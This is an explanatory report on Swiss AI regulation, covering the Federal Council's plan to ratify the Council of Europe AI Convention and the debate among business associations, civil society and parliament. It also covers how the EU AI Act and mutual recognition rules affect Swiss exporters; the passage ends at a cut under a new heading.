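# Swiss reactions to the government's approach to AI regulation: business, civil society and parliament

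## What the Federal Council decided in February 2025 and where the work stands

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Existing statutes such as the Data Protection Act apply to AI as to any other technology, and some sectors have begun to add their own rules. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, decided that Switzerland should ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention) and amend Swiss law to fit. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the European Union. The Federal Council does not plan a general law like the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system's use.

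Business associations, campaign groups, lawyers and members of parliament have since argued over whether this approach is too weak or too slow, and whether it serves Swiss firms that sell into the EU. They were still arguing in early December 2026, when the government had not yet published its draft law.

### The mandate and the options

In 2019 a federal working group found existing law broadly sufficient for AI. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) later judged that the situation had changed greatly, as public bodies and companies used AI in ever more fields and international rules appeared. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked for an overview of ways to regulate AI by the end of 2024. The task went to the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German) and the foreign ministry's Europe Division. The mandate left the outcome open, but officials had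 to start from existing Swiss law and look for approaches compatible with both the AI Convention and the EU AI Act.

The resulting report, OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), compares three approaches, each of which builds on the one before. The government based its choice on this report.

The least ambitious option was to carry on as before. Each federal office would keep amending the laws in its own field, and Switzerland would stay out of the AI Convention. OFCOM expected this option to cost the least, but it also expected offices to adopt different solutions and leave gaps on issues common to every field, such as a person's ability to find out how an AI system reached a decision.

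Many of the offices that would have to implement a purely sectoral approach shared that doubt. For BAKOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), officials sent a questionnaire to 66 federal bodies, and 41 replied. Eighty percent of the respondents thought such an approach insufficient. They doubted that every sector could regulate in time, feared that rules would become inconsistent, and thought it wasteful for each office to build up its own expertise. More than a third of the bodies did not answer, so the figure does not cover the whole administration.

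The middle option was to ratify the AI Convention and coordinate the necessary changes across the federal government. OFCOM outlined a minimal and a more extensive version of this option, which differ mainly in how much they would require of private companies.

| | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems too |
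| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors, in less detail | More private actors, in more detail, perhaps with an authority's confirmation |
| Discrimination | No extension of fundamental rights guarantees | Possible new rights and duties, including against private discrimination |
| New powers for supervisors | To investigate, but not to issue decisions or penalties | Possibly decisions and penalties as well |
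| Federal coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The most far-reaching approach was to ratify the AI Convention and also copy the EU's product rules, with the same risk levels and matching duties for suppliers and users of AI systems. OFCOM thought this could ease access to the EU market if Switzerland and the EU also extended their agreement on recognising each other's product checks. But Switzerland would then have about as much AI regulation as an EU member state.

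### The decision

The Federal Council took the middle course. Its short press notice, *AI regulation* (2025), announced that Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention, make the necessary amendments, and keep working on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport.

The approach aims to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights, and increase public trust in AI. The government expressly counts economic freedom, the constitutional right to choose an occupation and run a business, among those fundamental rights. A company that objects to a new reporting duty can therefore appeal to the same aim as a job applicant rejected by an algorithm. OFCOM called the three aims complementary, but there is still plenty of room to disagree about how much weight each should get.

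According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the office's current account of the policy, amendments should be as specific to each sector as possible. Rules that apply across all fields should cover only areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures accompany the law: talks within industries, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments.

This approach is only partly sectoral, although people often call it that. The draft is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, none of which belongs to a single sector. The overview report had already concluded that even the minimum version of ratification would need some cross-sector measures. It left the technical question of whether to put them in existing statutes or a new one for later. The decision therefore rules out a Swiss copy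 of the EU AI Act but leaves room for a new statute with some rules that apply to every sector.

OFCOM's account does not specify whether the government chose the minimum or the more extensive version. The government's wish to keep general rules few and its emphasis on voluntary measures suggest the minimum. The draft will determine how many private companies must assess the risks of their systems and whether a supervisor can penalise them.

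### What the AI Convention requires

The Council of Europe adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. Fifty-seven countries took part in the negotiations, which Switzerland chaired. The convention is the first binding agreement between governments on AI.

The treaty requires states that ratify it to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must also give effect to principles including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has harmed must have a way to seek redress, and some body must oversee compliance. States can largely decide how to meet these obligations, through statutes or by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply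 it to national security.

Article 16, on risk, requires the most additions to Swiss law. The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of factsheets for a working day with outside participants, explains what the article requires. A state needs a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose. Those responsible must repeat the assessment over a system's life, since some risks appear only after wide use or a technical change. They must document their findings and consider the views of those concerned, including affected people and outside experts. The effort should match the severity and likelihood of harm. In some cases the framework may also require tests before a system's first use.

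Swiss law has a similar but narrower duty. Under the Data Protection Act, a company or federal body must assess the impact of any data processing that carries a high risk to people's personality rights or fundamental rights. The Bundesamt für Justiz considers this insufficient for the AI Convention. The duty does not apply to systems that work without personal data, and it does not directly cover some rights, such as protection from discrimination, especially in the private sector. Skipping the assessment also brings no immediate penalty, although the federal data protection commissioner can order the assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs.

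The AI Convention does not itself ban any use of AI. If a state regards a use as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must consider whether a ban, a moratorium or another measure is necessary. The Bundesamt für Justiz gives emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) as examples of practices that Switzerland might prohibit, and considers the choice mainly political.

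The treaty applies directly to public authorities' use of AI. For private actors, a state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it intends to do so. Under the overview report's interpretation, this obligation applies only to the extent that fundamental rights have some effect between private parties. The standard Swiss example is equal pay for women and men, which an employee can claim from a private employer. Most fundamental rights protect people against the state and bind a company only where a statute extends them to private law.

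Neither signing nor ratifying the AI Convention by itself gives Swiss companies new duties. Ratified treaties become part of Swiss law, so a sufficiently precise treaty clause can bind people directly. The convention's provisions on the private sector are not that precise, because they require the state to act but let it choose the means. Companies' new duties will come from the amended Swiss statutes. Until those take effect, companies are subject to existing Swiss law and, if their business extends to the EU, possibly to the EU AI Act.

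However, OFCOM concluded that private-sector self-regulation would not be enough to meet the treaty's obligations. This limits the state's freedom and matters for the dispute over voluntary measures, because industry codes can supplement the law but, if OFCOM is right, cannot replace it.

### From draft to law

Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, as the jurist Burkhalter notes in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The signature declares an intention, and the treaty becomes binding only when Switzerland ratifies it after completing the domestic process.

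That process is deliberately slow. The Federal Office of Justice is writing the draft with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. The Federal Council then opens a consultation, normally of at least three months, in which cantons, parties, associations and anyone else may comment. Officials revise the text after evaluating the replies, and the government sends parliament a bill with an explanatory report (the dispatch). Both chambers must agree on the wording. Opponents then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a popular vote. The treaty is also open to such a referendum.

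The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* describes a bill to be submitted for consultation by the end of 2026. An earlier version of OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* page gave the same date for a consultation draft. Some early press reports said parliament would receive the law by then, but consultation takes place before a bill goes to parliament.

The Federal Office of Justice sought outside views before drafting was complete. It held a working day on 27 October 2025 on nine subjects, including impact assessments, possible bans, supervision, technical standards and research. The office wanted a method for impact assessments that would be precise enough to prevent harm and simple enough to use, without duplicating the data protection assessment.

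A year later, the timetable had slipped. OFCOM now expects the consultation in spring 2027 and gives no reason for the later date. That puts the government some months behind the Chancellery's target of a submission by the end of 2026, but it could still come close to meeting OFCOM's earlier promise if the ministries finish the draft in December.

Parliament will wait much longer for a bill than the early reports suggested. A consultation that opens in spring 2027 would probably run into the summer, and officials would then need time to revise the text, so a bill before the end of 2027 would be fast. Federal elections are in October 2027, so the members who have pressed the government on AI may not be the ones who vote on the law.

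### The documents of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of the state of the work and of OFCOM's first results, as Inside IT reported in *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The results are two documents, both from the legally non-binding part of the policy.

One is a report on sectoral measures, for which OFCOM surveyed all federal agencies and compiled what they are doing or planning on AI in fields such as transport, energy, health and media. It updates the 2024 survey, which covered the period only up to the summer of that year. The inventory is useful for judging the sectoral approach because much of the policy consists of separate amendments that no single bill will contain. However, it cannot show whether the agencies will carry out their plans or whether the measures together will meet the AI Convention's requirements.

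The other is a guide for voluntary AI codes. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* repeats OFCOM's description of it as a toolkit for associations and companies. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for drawing up a code. According to the Swiss Federal Administration, an advisory board meeting under Rösti had already discussed ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries.

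An association that takes up the offer and writes a code in the winter of 2026 must do so before it knows what the law will require of its members, and may have to rewrite the code once the draft appears. The wider plan for non-binding measures, which is meant to set out what codes and standards should contribute alongside the law, was also due by the end of 2026. In late October, OFCOM was still describing that plan as yet to be drawn up.

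## Business associations and civil society on whether existing law is enough

Business associations welcomed the February 2025 decision almost at once, while campaigners called it timid. Both groups accept that existing Swiss law applies to AI, and neither asks for a single AI law. They disagree about how much the existing statutes leave out and how soon parliament should fill the gaps.

### The business case for small repairs

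On the day of the decision, the Swiss business federation economiesuisse published *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025). The article argues that AI is already subject to law, and that many Swiss laws are "AI-ready" because they apply whatever tool a person uses. economiesuisse therefore wants lawmakers to wait until a concrete gap or abuse appears and address it in the sector concerned, rather than restrict the technology in advance to prevent every possible problem. It fears that strict or detailed rules would slow innovation and put Swiss firms at a disadvantage against competitors in countries with lighter rules. Two weeks later its president, Christoph Mäder, argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln* (2025) that a stable, technology-neutral framework also leads companies to invest because it lets them plan.

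The Swiss Bankers Association makes the same case in more detail. Its *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025) lists the laws that already bind anyone who develops or uses AI, including those on data protection, financial markets, personality rights, fair competition and copyright. The association calls these laws "largely sufficient as a basis" and says the difficulty is in applying them, through technical and organisational measures that suit AI. It would accept new rules where AI creates a risk or significantly increases one, provided that officials first assess what the rules would cost and achieve.

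Banks use AI to detect fraud and money laundering, under financial market rules that also cover AI. The Swiss Bankers Association thinks it is worth examining whether comparable rules could apply in every sector, for the sake of fair competition. This suggestion is slightly at odds with the rest of the business associations' case. The bankers' confidence in existing law is based partly on rules that retailers and recruitment agencies do not have to follow.

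Other associations put more weight on self-regulation. Ottavia Masserini of digitalswitzerland, an organisation that promotes digitalisation, praised the government's emphasis on self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy in Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?*. Swico, the digital industry's association, similarly welcomed the approach as pragmatic in its *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2025* (2025) and warned parliament against legislating before the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law.

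### The growth study behind the 11 percent

economiesuisse backs its warning about over-regulation with a large number: AI could add 80 to 85 billion francs a year to Swiss economic output, or about 11%. The number comes from Implement Consulting Group's *Das wirtschaftliche Potential von KI für die Schweiz* (2024), which Google commissioned. economiesuisse's director, Monika Rühl, wrote one of the forewords and warned there against regulating the technology to death. Mäder later described the study as one that economiesuisse had published together with Google. A follow-up, Implement Consulting Group's *Accelerating innovation with AI in Switzerland*, repeats the figure, and this time Google and digitalswitzerland commissioned the work.

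The consultants discuss all kinds of AI, but their growth estimate covers only generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Using European statistics, an American database of job tasks and earlier research by Goldman Sachs, they estimate that generative AI could perform 20 to 30% of the work activities in the jobs it affects. They expect it to assist people in 66% of Swiss jobs, raising productivity by 65 to 68 billion francs. In another 8% of jobs it could take over more than half of the tasks, and the time this frees for other work is worth 19 to 21 billion. They subtract up to 4 billion from the total because some displaced workers will be less productive in their new jobs.

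The result is an upper estimate under favourable assumptions. It applies to a single peak year about a decade away, and only if Switzerland adopts generative AI faster than its European competitors. Implement Consulting Group warns of great uncertainty about capabilities and timing. It also notes that existing growth forecasts may already include part of the gain, since they include some contribution from new technology.

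The study's estimate that a five-year delay in adoption would cut the gain from 11% to 3% matters more to the dispute over regulation. But the consultants modelled late adoption regardless of its cause, not the effect of any law. To use the figure against a particular duty, such as telling job applicants that software has scored them, economiesuisse would need evidence that the duty would delay companies' adoption of AI by years, and its February 2025 statements contain none. The head of Google Switzerland argues in her foreword to the study that transparency, fairness and data protection strengthen trust in AI. If so, some rules might speed up adoption.

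### The critics' case for going further

AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss arm of a non-profit that investigates automated systems and their effects on people, set out its demands in *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), three months before the decision. It doubts that a single AI law could achieve its aims. It prefers targeted changes in different fields, supplemented by general requirements such as protection against discrimination, and it wants rules that are technology-neutral where possible. The form of regulation it proposes is close to what the government chose and what the business associations recommend.

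The content is far more demanding. AlgorithmWatch wants:

- a ban on discrimination that also binds private actors, with a lighter burden of proof and the possibility of collective legal action
- compulsory impact assessments, and public registers of the systems that authorities use
- a right for people to learn when an algorithm contributed to an authority's decision about them, even in part, and to receive reasons
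- bans on a few uses, among them biometric recognition in public places, most emotion recognition and social scoring

AlgorithmWatch CH also wants action on the market power of large technology companies and on AI's use of energy and water. In September 2024 it handed the government an appeal on discrimination, backed by 45 organisations, more than 70 figures from research and business, and members of parliament from six parties.

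The February decision gave AlgorithmWatch the first step it had asked for, ratification of the AI Convention. Swissinfo quoted AlgorithmWatch as calling the strategy "a step in the right direction" but "timid and not very far-sighted". The Alternative Liste, a small left-wing party in Zurich, said much the same in a newspaper column nine days after the decision. It read the government's wording as an invitation to business to choose its own rules while officials dealt with risks case by case. The column follows AlgorithmWatch's paper closely, in places almost sentence by sentence, so it is more a sign that a party has taken up AlgorithmWatch's demands than a separate assessment.

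By June 2026 the tone had sharpened. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, the journalist Heimann interviewed Angela Müller, director of AlgorithmWatch CH, for the news site Watson. The headline attributes the slow pace of Swiss regulation to intensive lobbying. Müller argues that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta have both market power and power over public opinion, and that democracies should set conditions before AI products reach the market.

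The lobbying charge is plausible but hard to prove from the public record. The associations openly asked for a light approach and got one, and economiesuisse made its economic case with a study that Google had commissioned, but this doesn't show that they slowed the drafting. Swiss legislation is slow anyway, and OFCOM has given no reason for moving the consultation to spring 2027.

### What the government's lawyers found

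Each camp can find support in the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the legal analysis behind the overview report. The office concluded that Swiss law applies fully to AI and that existing provisions would already implement part of the AI Convention. It also found that Switzerland would have to change its law to ratify the treaty and, more generally, to meet the challenges AI poses. The additions it considered necessary mainly concern transparency, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and oversight.

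economiesuisse leans on the first conclusion and treats the second as a matter of spot repairs. In several fields that is a fair reading. On intellectual property, civil liability and criminal responsibility, the Bundesamt für Justiz found that current rules can in principle answer the questions AI raises. It also saw no immediate need to amend the law that protects democratic processes, although disinformation and the labelling of AI-generated content remain open problems. Some of what AlgorithmWatch and the Alternative Liste want for public debate belongs to a separate bill on online platforms.

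The business associations' case is weakest on oversight. Switzerland has a data protection commissioner, a financial market supervisor and other authorities with partial responsibility for AI, but according to the Bundesamt für Justiz, none of them covers the whole AI Convention, and not all are as independent as the treaty requires. Parliament will have to give one or more authorities responsibility for this oversight. The bankers' view that the challenge lies mostly in implementation therefore applies better to banks, whose supervisor already examines how they manage AI, than to employers in industries without such a supervisor.

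The evidence also does not favour closing every gap sector by sector. BAKOM found that sectors face similar problems with AI, such as opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, though their importance varies by sector. If the same gap appears in banking, health and recruitment, one general rule is simpler than three special ones. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, made this case to Swissinfo and preferred cross-sector regulation to fragmented minimum rules. The government partly concedes the point by planning a few general rules in areas central to fundamental rights, and economiesuisse has not objected to this plan.

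Whether Switzerland needs new bans on AI systems depends on who uses them. The constitution already forbids the state to interfere with fundamental rights without a basis in law. The Bundesamt für Justiz therefore considers an explicit ban on state use largely symbolic unless voters write it into the constitution, because parliament could lift it at any time. The constitutional limit does not apply to private companies, so parliament would have to pass a law to stop a shop from using AI to detect its customers' emotions.

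### A job applicant whom software rejects

Recruitment is one example of how the gaps can affect a person. Suppose a private company uses software to sort job applications and turns down an applicant, who sees only the rejection. The software may be biased because its training data are old or unrepresentative, its designers chose the wrong variables, or the company uses it badly.

Much then depends on whether a human took part in the decision. If the software decided alone, the Data Protection Act requires the company to tell the applicant and let them state their view, and the applicant can ask for the logic behind the decision. If the software only produced a score and a recruiter made the choice, these rights do not apply, even if the recruiter followed the score every time. The company must still follow general principles such as accuracy and proportionality, but an applicant who does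 not know about the score has little reason to invoke them.

Discrimination law is just as uneven. Except on equal pay, the constitution's ban on discrimination does not directly bind private employers, so a job applicant has to rely on a patchwork of statutes. The Bundesamt für Justiz describes these statutes in its factsheets.

| The applicant's situation | Swiss law today | What would improve it |
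|---|---|---|
| Software alone made the decision | Company must inform; applicant may comment and ask for the logic | Easier ways to enforce these rights |
| Software gave a score and a recruiter decided | These rights do not apply | Extending them to partly automated decisions |
| Bias by sex | The Gender Equality Act covers private employment | Easier proof |
| Bias against a disabled person | The disability act covers federal jobs but not private ones | A revision that the government proposed in late 2024, covering all employment |
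| Bias by origin or age | No general ban; clauses protecting personality may support a claim | A ban on discrimination between private parties |

Even where a statute helps, the applicant has to show that discrimination took place, which is very difficult when the system is opaque. Without information about the score, the applicant may never get as far as arguing discrimination.

The AI Convention would close only some of these gaps. Its article on remedies covers decisions based substantially on an AI system as well as those made by a system alone, and the Bundesamt für Justiz thinks that parliament needs to act on partly automated decisions. The office also mentions a duty to analyse the risk of discrimination as one possible measure. But the treaty creates no new fundamental rights. It requires protection against discrimination by AI to be as effective as protection against discrimination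 without AI, and Swiss law has no general ban on employers rejecting someone for their age, even when a person makes the decision.

A general ban on private discrimination is therefore a political choice that goes beyond the treaty. AlgorithmWatch has a good argument for it, because one biased product can repeat the same error at many employers. economiesuisse could fairly reply that such a ban would regulate far more than AI. The smaller change, telling applicants about the score, is much harder to oppose on business grounds because it restricts no technology and would fit in a law companies already have to follow.

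*No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bär & Karrer, points out that the treaty gives private persons no legal claims. Ratification alone will therefore not help the applicant in the meantime.

### What industries have promised

Business associations hope that voluntary commitments will meet part of the need for AI rules, but so far there are few to assess. The Bundesamt für Justiz cites the Swiss Press Council's guidelines on AI as an example of a sector writing its own rules, and notes that companies already use international technical standards. Swico says that the industry has committed itself to clear principles and points to documents from three American companies: Google's principles on software, IBM's on trust and transparency, and a Microsoft report on responsible AI. It also names an alliance of technology companies that develops ways to tell camera photographs from AI-generated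 images. The company documents are policies of global suppliers, and a job applicant cannot learn from them how a Swiss employer will use a score.

The government's advisory board discussed the media and energy industries' ideas on 10 February 2026. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants from politics, business, research and civil society broadly welcomed combining law with voluntary measures, because laws take years and some measures can start sooner. This is a sensible argument for using voluntary codes until laws are in place. However, the account comes from the government that convened the meeting, and it records ideas but no commitments that anyone could check.

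The value of a code depends on who backs it. In pure self-regulation, an industry writes and polices its own rules. In co-regulation, the state takes part, for example by approving a code or referring to a technical standard in a statute. Swiss data protection law has such mechanisms, but the Bundesamt für Justiz found none for AI, and the draft law will have to settle whether to introduce them. AlgorithmWatch would limit even co-regulation. It wants the essential rules in statutes because it regards standards bodies as opaque and dominated by industry. Since OFCOM has concluded that self-regulation cannot satisfy the AI Convention, digitalswitzerland's praise is best read as support for self-regulation as a supplement to the law.

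### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting early

Netzwoche's *Überbordende Digitalregulierung* (2026) describes the EU's attempt to slim down its complex digital rules with a package called the Digital Omnibus, which was failing against political resistance as of late August 2026. The article concludes that rules are hard to remove once they exist and that Switzerland should hold back. Waiting would also let Switzerland learn from other countries' mistakes, as economiesuisse recommends.

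This argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements, which can become obsolete when the technology changes. A duty to tell people that software influenced a decision about them does not depend on how the software works, so the argument is weak against it. The business associations themselves praise technology-neutral law because it lasts. If they are right, this kind of transparency duty is among the safest rules to enact early.

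The timetable for new rules has slipped, which extends the time in which an employer can use scores without telling applicants about them. Before the February 2025 decision, Swissinfo's *Switzerland in no rush to tame artificial intelligence* noted that a referendum could add a couple of years to the process. Soon after the decision, AL Zürich expected rules in about 2028 and called that too late. A bill is now unlikely before the end of 2027, so even 2028 looks optimistic.

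Delay has drawbacks for companies too. The law firm Homburger says in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the Swiss approach could allow flexible solutions, but that nobody yet knows which amendments the government will propose or which of them will become law. This leaves companies without the planning certainty that Mäder wants. The underlying legal analysis covers developments only up to 31 August 2024, so it will be more than two and a half years old when the consultation opens. Officials waited in order to avoid outdated rules, but they will have to check whether their own findings still hold.

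## Whether the Swiss approach works for firms that sell into the EU

The EU AI Act applies to Swiss companies' business in the EU whatever the Swiss parliament decides, so these companies can learn some of their future duties without waiting for the Swiss draft. It remains open whether Switzerland should adopt similar rules, and whether exporters would benefit if it did.

### How the EU AI Act reaches Swiss firms

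The Act distinguishes between providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. A Swiss provider falls under the Act when it first places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there.

The Act also applies to Swiss providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output in the EU. The Bundesamt für Justiz gives the example of a Swiss company that sends AI-generated texts to customers in the EU. Another is a Swiss contractor that uses a high-risk system to analyse data for an EU company and sends back the results. EU lawmakers wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their systems outside the EU.

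The EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the EU market, but its rule on outputs seems to include providers who never did. A Zurich software firm whose customer uses the results in Munich therefore cannot be sure that it is exempt. The Bundesamt für Justiz thinks the EU intended the Act to apply broadly.

### Duties, fines and dates

The Act imposes no duties for minimal-risk systems and only transparency duties for some others. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use good-quality data, check for bias, keep detailed documentation and run a quality management system. Before selling the system, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must continue to monitor the system after the sale.

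A Swiss provider of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU, who answers to the authorities there. The Bundesamt für Justiz sees a possible conflict with Swiss criminal law, which forbids acting for a foreign state without permission. A representative who hands EU authorities information held in Switzerland might break that rule.

Fines for breaching these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices the limits are 35 million euros or 7%. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a small Swiss firm with a turnover of 20 million euros would risk at most 600,000 euros for breaching a high-risk duty.

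The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, changed the timetable. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can handle many tasks | 2 August 2025 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
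| New bans on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

High-risk systems already on the EU market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. Manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model under this exemption. This helps makers of long-lived equipment more than software firms, which revise their products often.

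Netzwoche reported in August 2026 that the EU's wider attempt to simplify its digital rules was failing. The part on AI had already passed, but it mostly postpones duties or moves them to other laws, so Swiss exporters have more time but still need to prepare.

### Compatible rules or a copy of the Act

On the day of the February 2025 decision, economiesuisse called for Swiss rules that are compatible with foreign ones, especially the EU's, to avoid new trade barriers. It also rejected legislation modelled on the EU AI Act. The federation finds some of the Act's ideas inspiring but does not think Switzerland can simply copy them.

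Gabriel Meier of MLL Legal draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade ties. Meier told Swissinfo that Switzerland should adopt one overarching framework close to the EU AI Act, since companies active in the EU must comply with the Act anyway. That is a good reason to think a similar Swiss law would cost exporters little, but it does not show that they would benefit from one, and it does not address firms that do not export.

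economiesuisse's position has a gap too. It is easy to write Swiss rules that a company can follow alongside the EU's. Removing trade barriers for products is harder, because the EU must accept Swiss checks as equal to its own, and for that, according to OFCOM, Swiss law would need duties equivalent to the Act's in key respects. economiesuisse cannot have barrier-free trade in every product that contains high-risk AI and also reject everything in the Act.

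Many businesses also want to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss burdens that go beyond those on competitors in the EU. Homburger describes this as an aim of the government's approach, whereas OFCOM's overview report attributes the wish to companies and members of the advisory board. Such burdens could arise even without a Swiss AI act, because the AI Convention requires risk assessments. If the Swiss version requires different documents from the EU's, an exporter will have to prepare two sets. The draft law could prevent this by accepting EU documentation where it covers the same risks.

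Lara Burkhalter of the Bern University of Applied Sciences advises always considering the EU AI Act's effect outside the EU, even if Switzerland takes its own approach. Companies can follow this advice now, but it does not settle how closely lawmakers should follow the EU.

### Product certification and the mutual recognition agreement

Many industrial products need a conformity assessment before sale, and for riskier products an independent body has to carry it out. Under the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU, one assessment is enough for both markets. If a Swiss body certifies a lift, for example, the manufacturer can sell it in the EU without a second assessment. OFCOM estimates that the agreement covers about two thirds, by value, of trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU.

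The agreement depends on Swiss and EU law being equivalent. When the EU substantially revises its rules for a product, Switzerland must adapt its own, and the two sides must then update the relevant chapter. For some years the EU has refused such updates because of a wider dispute over how its agreements with Switzerland should work. Medical devices lost recognition in May 2021 for this reason, although Switzerland had already matched the EU's new rules.

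The EU AI Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors in the Swiss-EU mutual recognition agreement, which does not yet cover the Act's requirements. If a lift's safety system uses high-risk AI, a Swiss body can still assess the lift, but a body in the EU will have to assess the AI, and the manufacturer will also need an EU representative for the AI part. OFCOM expected this extra work to begin in August 2027, but the EU's digital omnibus has since postponed it by a year.

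The Bundesamt für Justiz identifies two steps that would remove these barriers. Switzerland would have to align its product rules with the Act's, and the two sides would have to extend the MRA to AI. Without that extension, the EU would not recognise Swiss assessments of AI even if Switzerland copied the whole Act.

This weakens the market-access case for a general law. Switzerland could take the first step, which concerns product rules, by amending the laws on lifts, toys and other affected goods, without regulating recruitment software or credit scoring in the same way. Sector-by-sector alignment would also fit the February 2025 decision. Meier's approach would be more uniform, but that alone would not get a product recognised.

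The second step depends on a much broader package of agreements between Switzerland and the EU. According to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), the two sides signed the package on 2 March 2026, and it includes an update of the MRA. The update will enter into force with the rest of the package. OFCOM considers an extension to AI possible only after that, in 2028 at the earliest.

The Swiss parliament has not finished considering the EU package. After about 24 hours of debate, the upper house backed much of it but tightened the rules on referendums and immigration (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). Two lower-house committees disagree about how to put the agreements to a vote (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the package in late November with 584 votes in favour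 (Le News, *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland*, 2026). Even if everything goes well, an extension to AI will probably come after the product duties begin on 2 August 2028.

### A firm selling recruitment software in Germany

A firm in Bern that sells applicant-ranking software to employers in Germany must meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, because it places the software on the EU market. The National Law Review notes that employment is one of these uses and that the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

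A Swiss copy of the Act would save this firm almost nothing. The firm checks its own software, because biometric systems are currently the only ones that involve an outside assessment body among the high-risk uses the Act lists separately from regulated products. The MRA would not help because it covers industrial products. The firm would also still need its EU representative.

The added cost would also be small if the firm sells the same version in both countries, since it must already test the data and write the documentation for Germany. A Swiss copy of the rule would mainly affect Swiss applicants and competitors that sell only at home. Without one, the Bern firm must check the product it sells in Germany for bias, but has no equivalent Swiss duty for a separate Zurich version. This is a reason to consider such a rule to protect applicants, but it has little to do with exports.

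### A maker of medical devices or machines

A product containing AI counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or itself the regulated product. The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

Walder Wyss' *Newsletter Life Science Law January 2026* (2026) lists finding anomalies in scans among the uses of AI. For now, copying the EU's AI rules into Swiss law would not make it easier to sell a medical device that does this in the EU. Because mutual recognition for medical devices lapsed in 2021, the manufacturer already needs an EU assessment body and an EU representative, and the AI check becomes part of the same procedure. If Switzerland and the EU restored recognition for medical devices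 and extended it to AI, the manufacturer could use a Swiss body for both, and matching Swiss rules would then be worth having.

Switzerland also risks copying EU rules that are about to change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into the EU's medical device law. The German electrical industry association ZVEI supports this move in E-HEALTH-COM (2026). It was still a proposal when the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) commented on it in July.

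The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) hopes that Switzerland will learn from the EU's experience with medical device regulation. According to SATW's *High-risk AI system MedTech*, Swiss manufacturers are launching affected products in the US first. If so, some of them may care as much about American approval as about EU approval, and a Swiss copy of the EU's AI Act would not help them get approved in the US.

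The omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of most of the Act, a change the EU is also considering for medical devices. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle need one assessment rather than two, although much depends on what the Commission writes.

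A Swiss machine maker therefore has little to gain from a general AI law modelled on the EU's. It needs Swiss machinery rules that keep pace with the EU's and an updated machinery chapter in the mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the EU. The EU calls the change a move to "a sectoral approach". If Switzerland had begun copying the EU law in full in early 2025, it would already have had to rewrite its version. The change supports the Federal Council's method for this industry, provided the responsible Swiss office adapts its rules in time.

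### A firm that sells only in Switzerland

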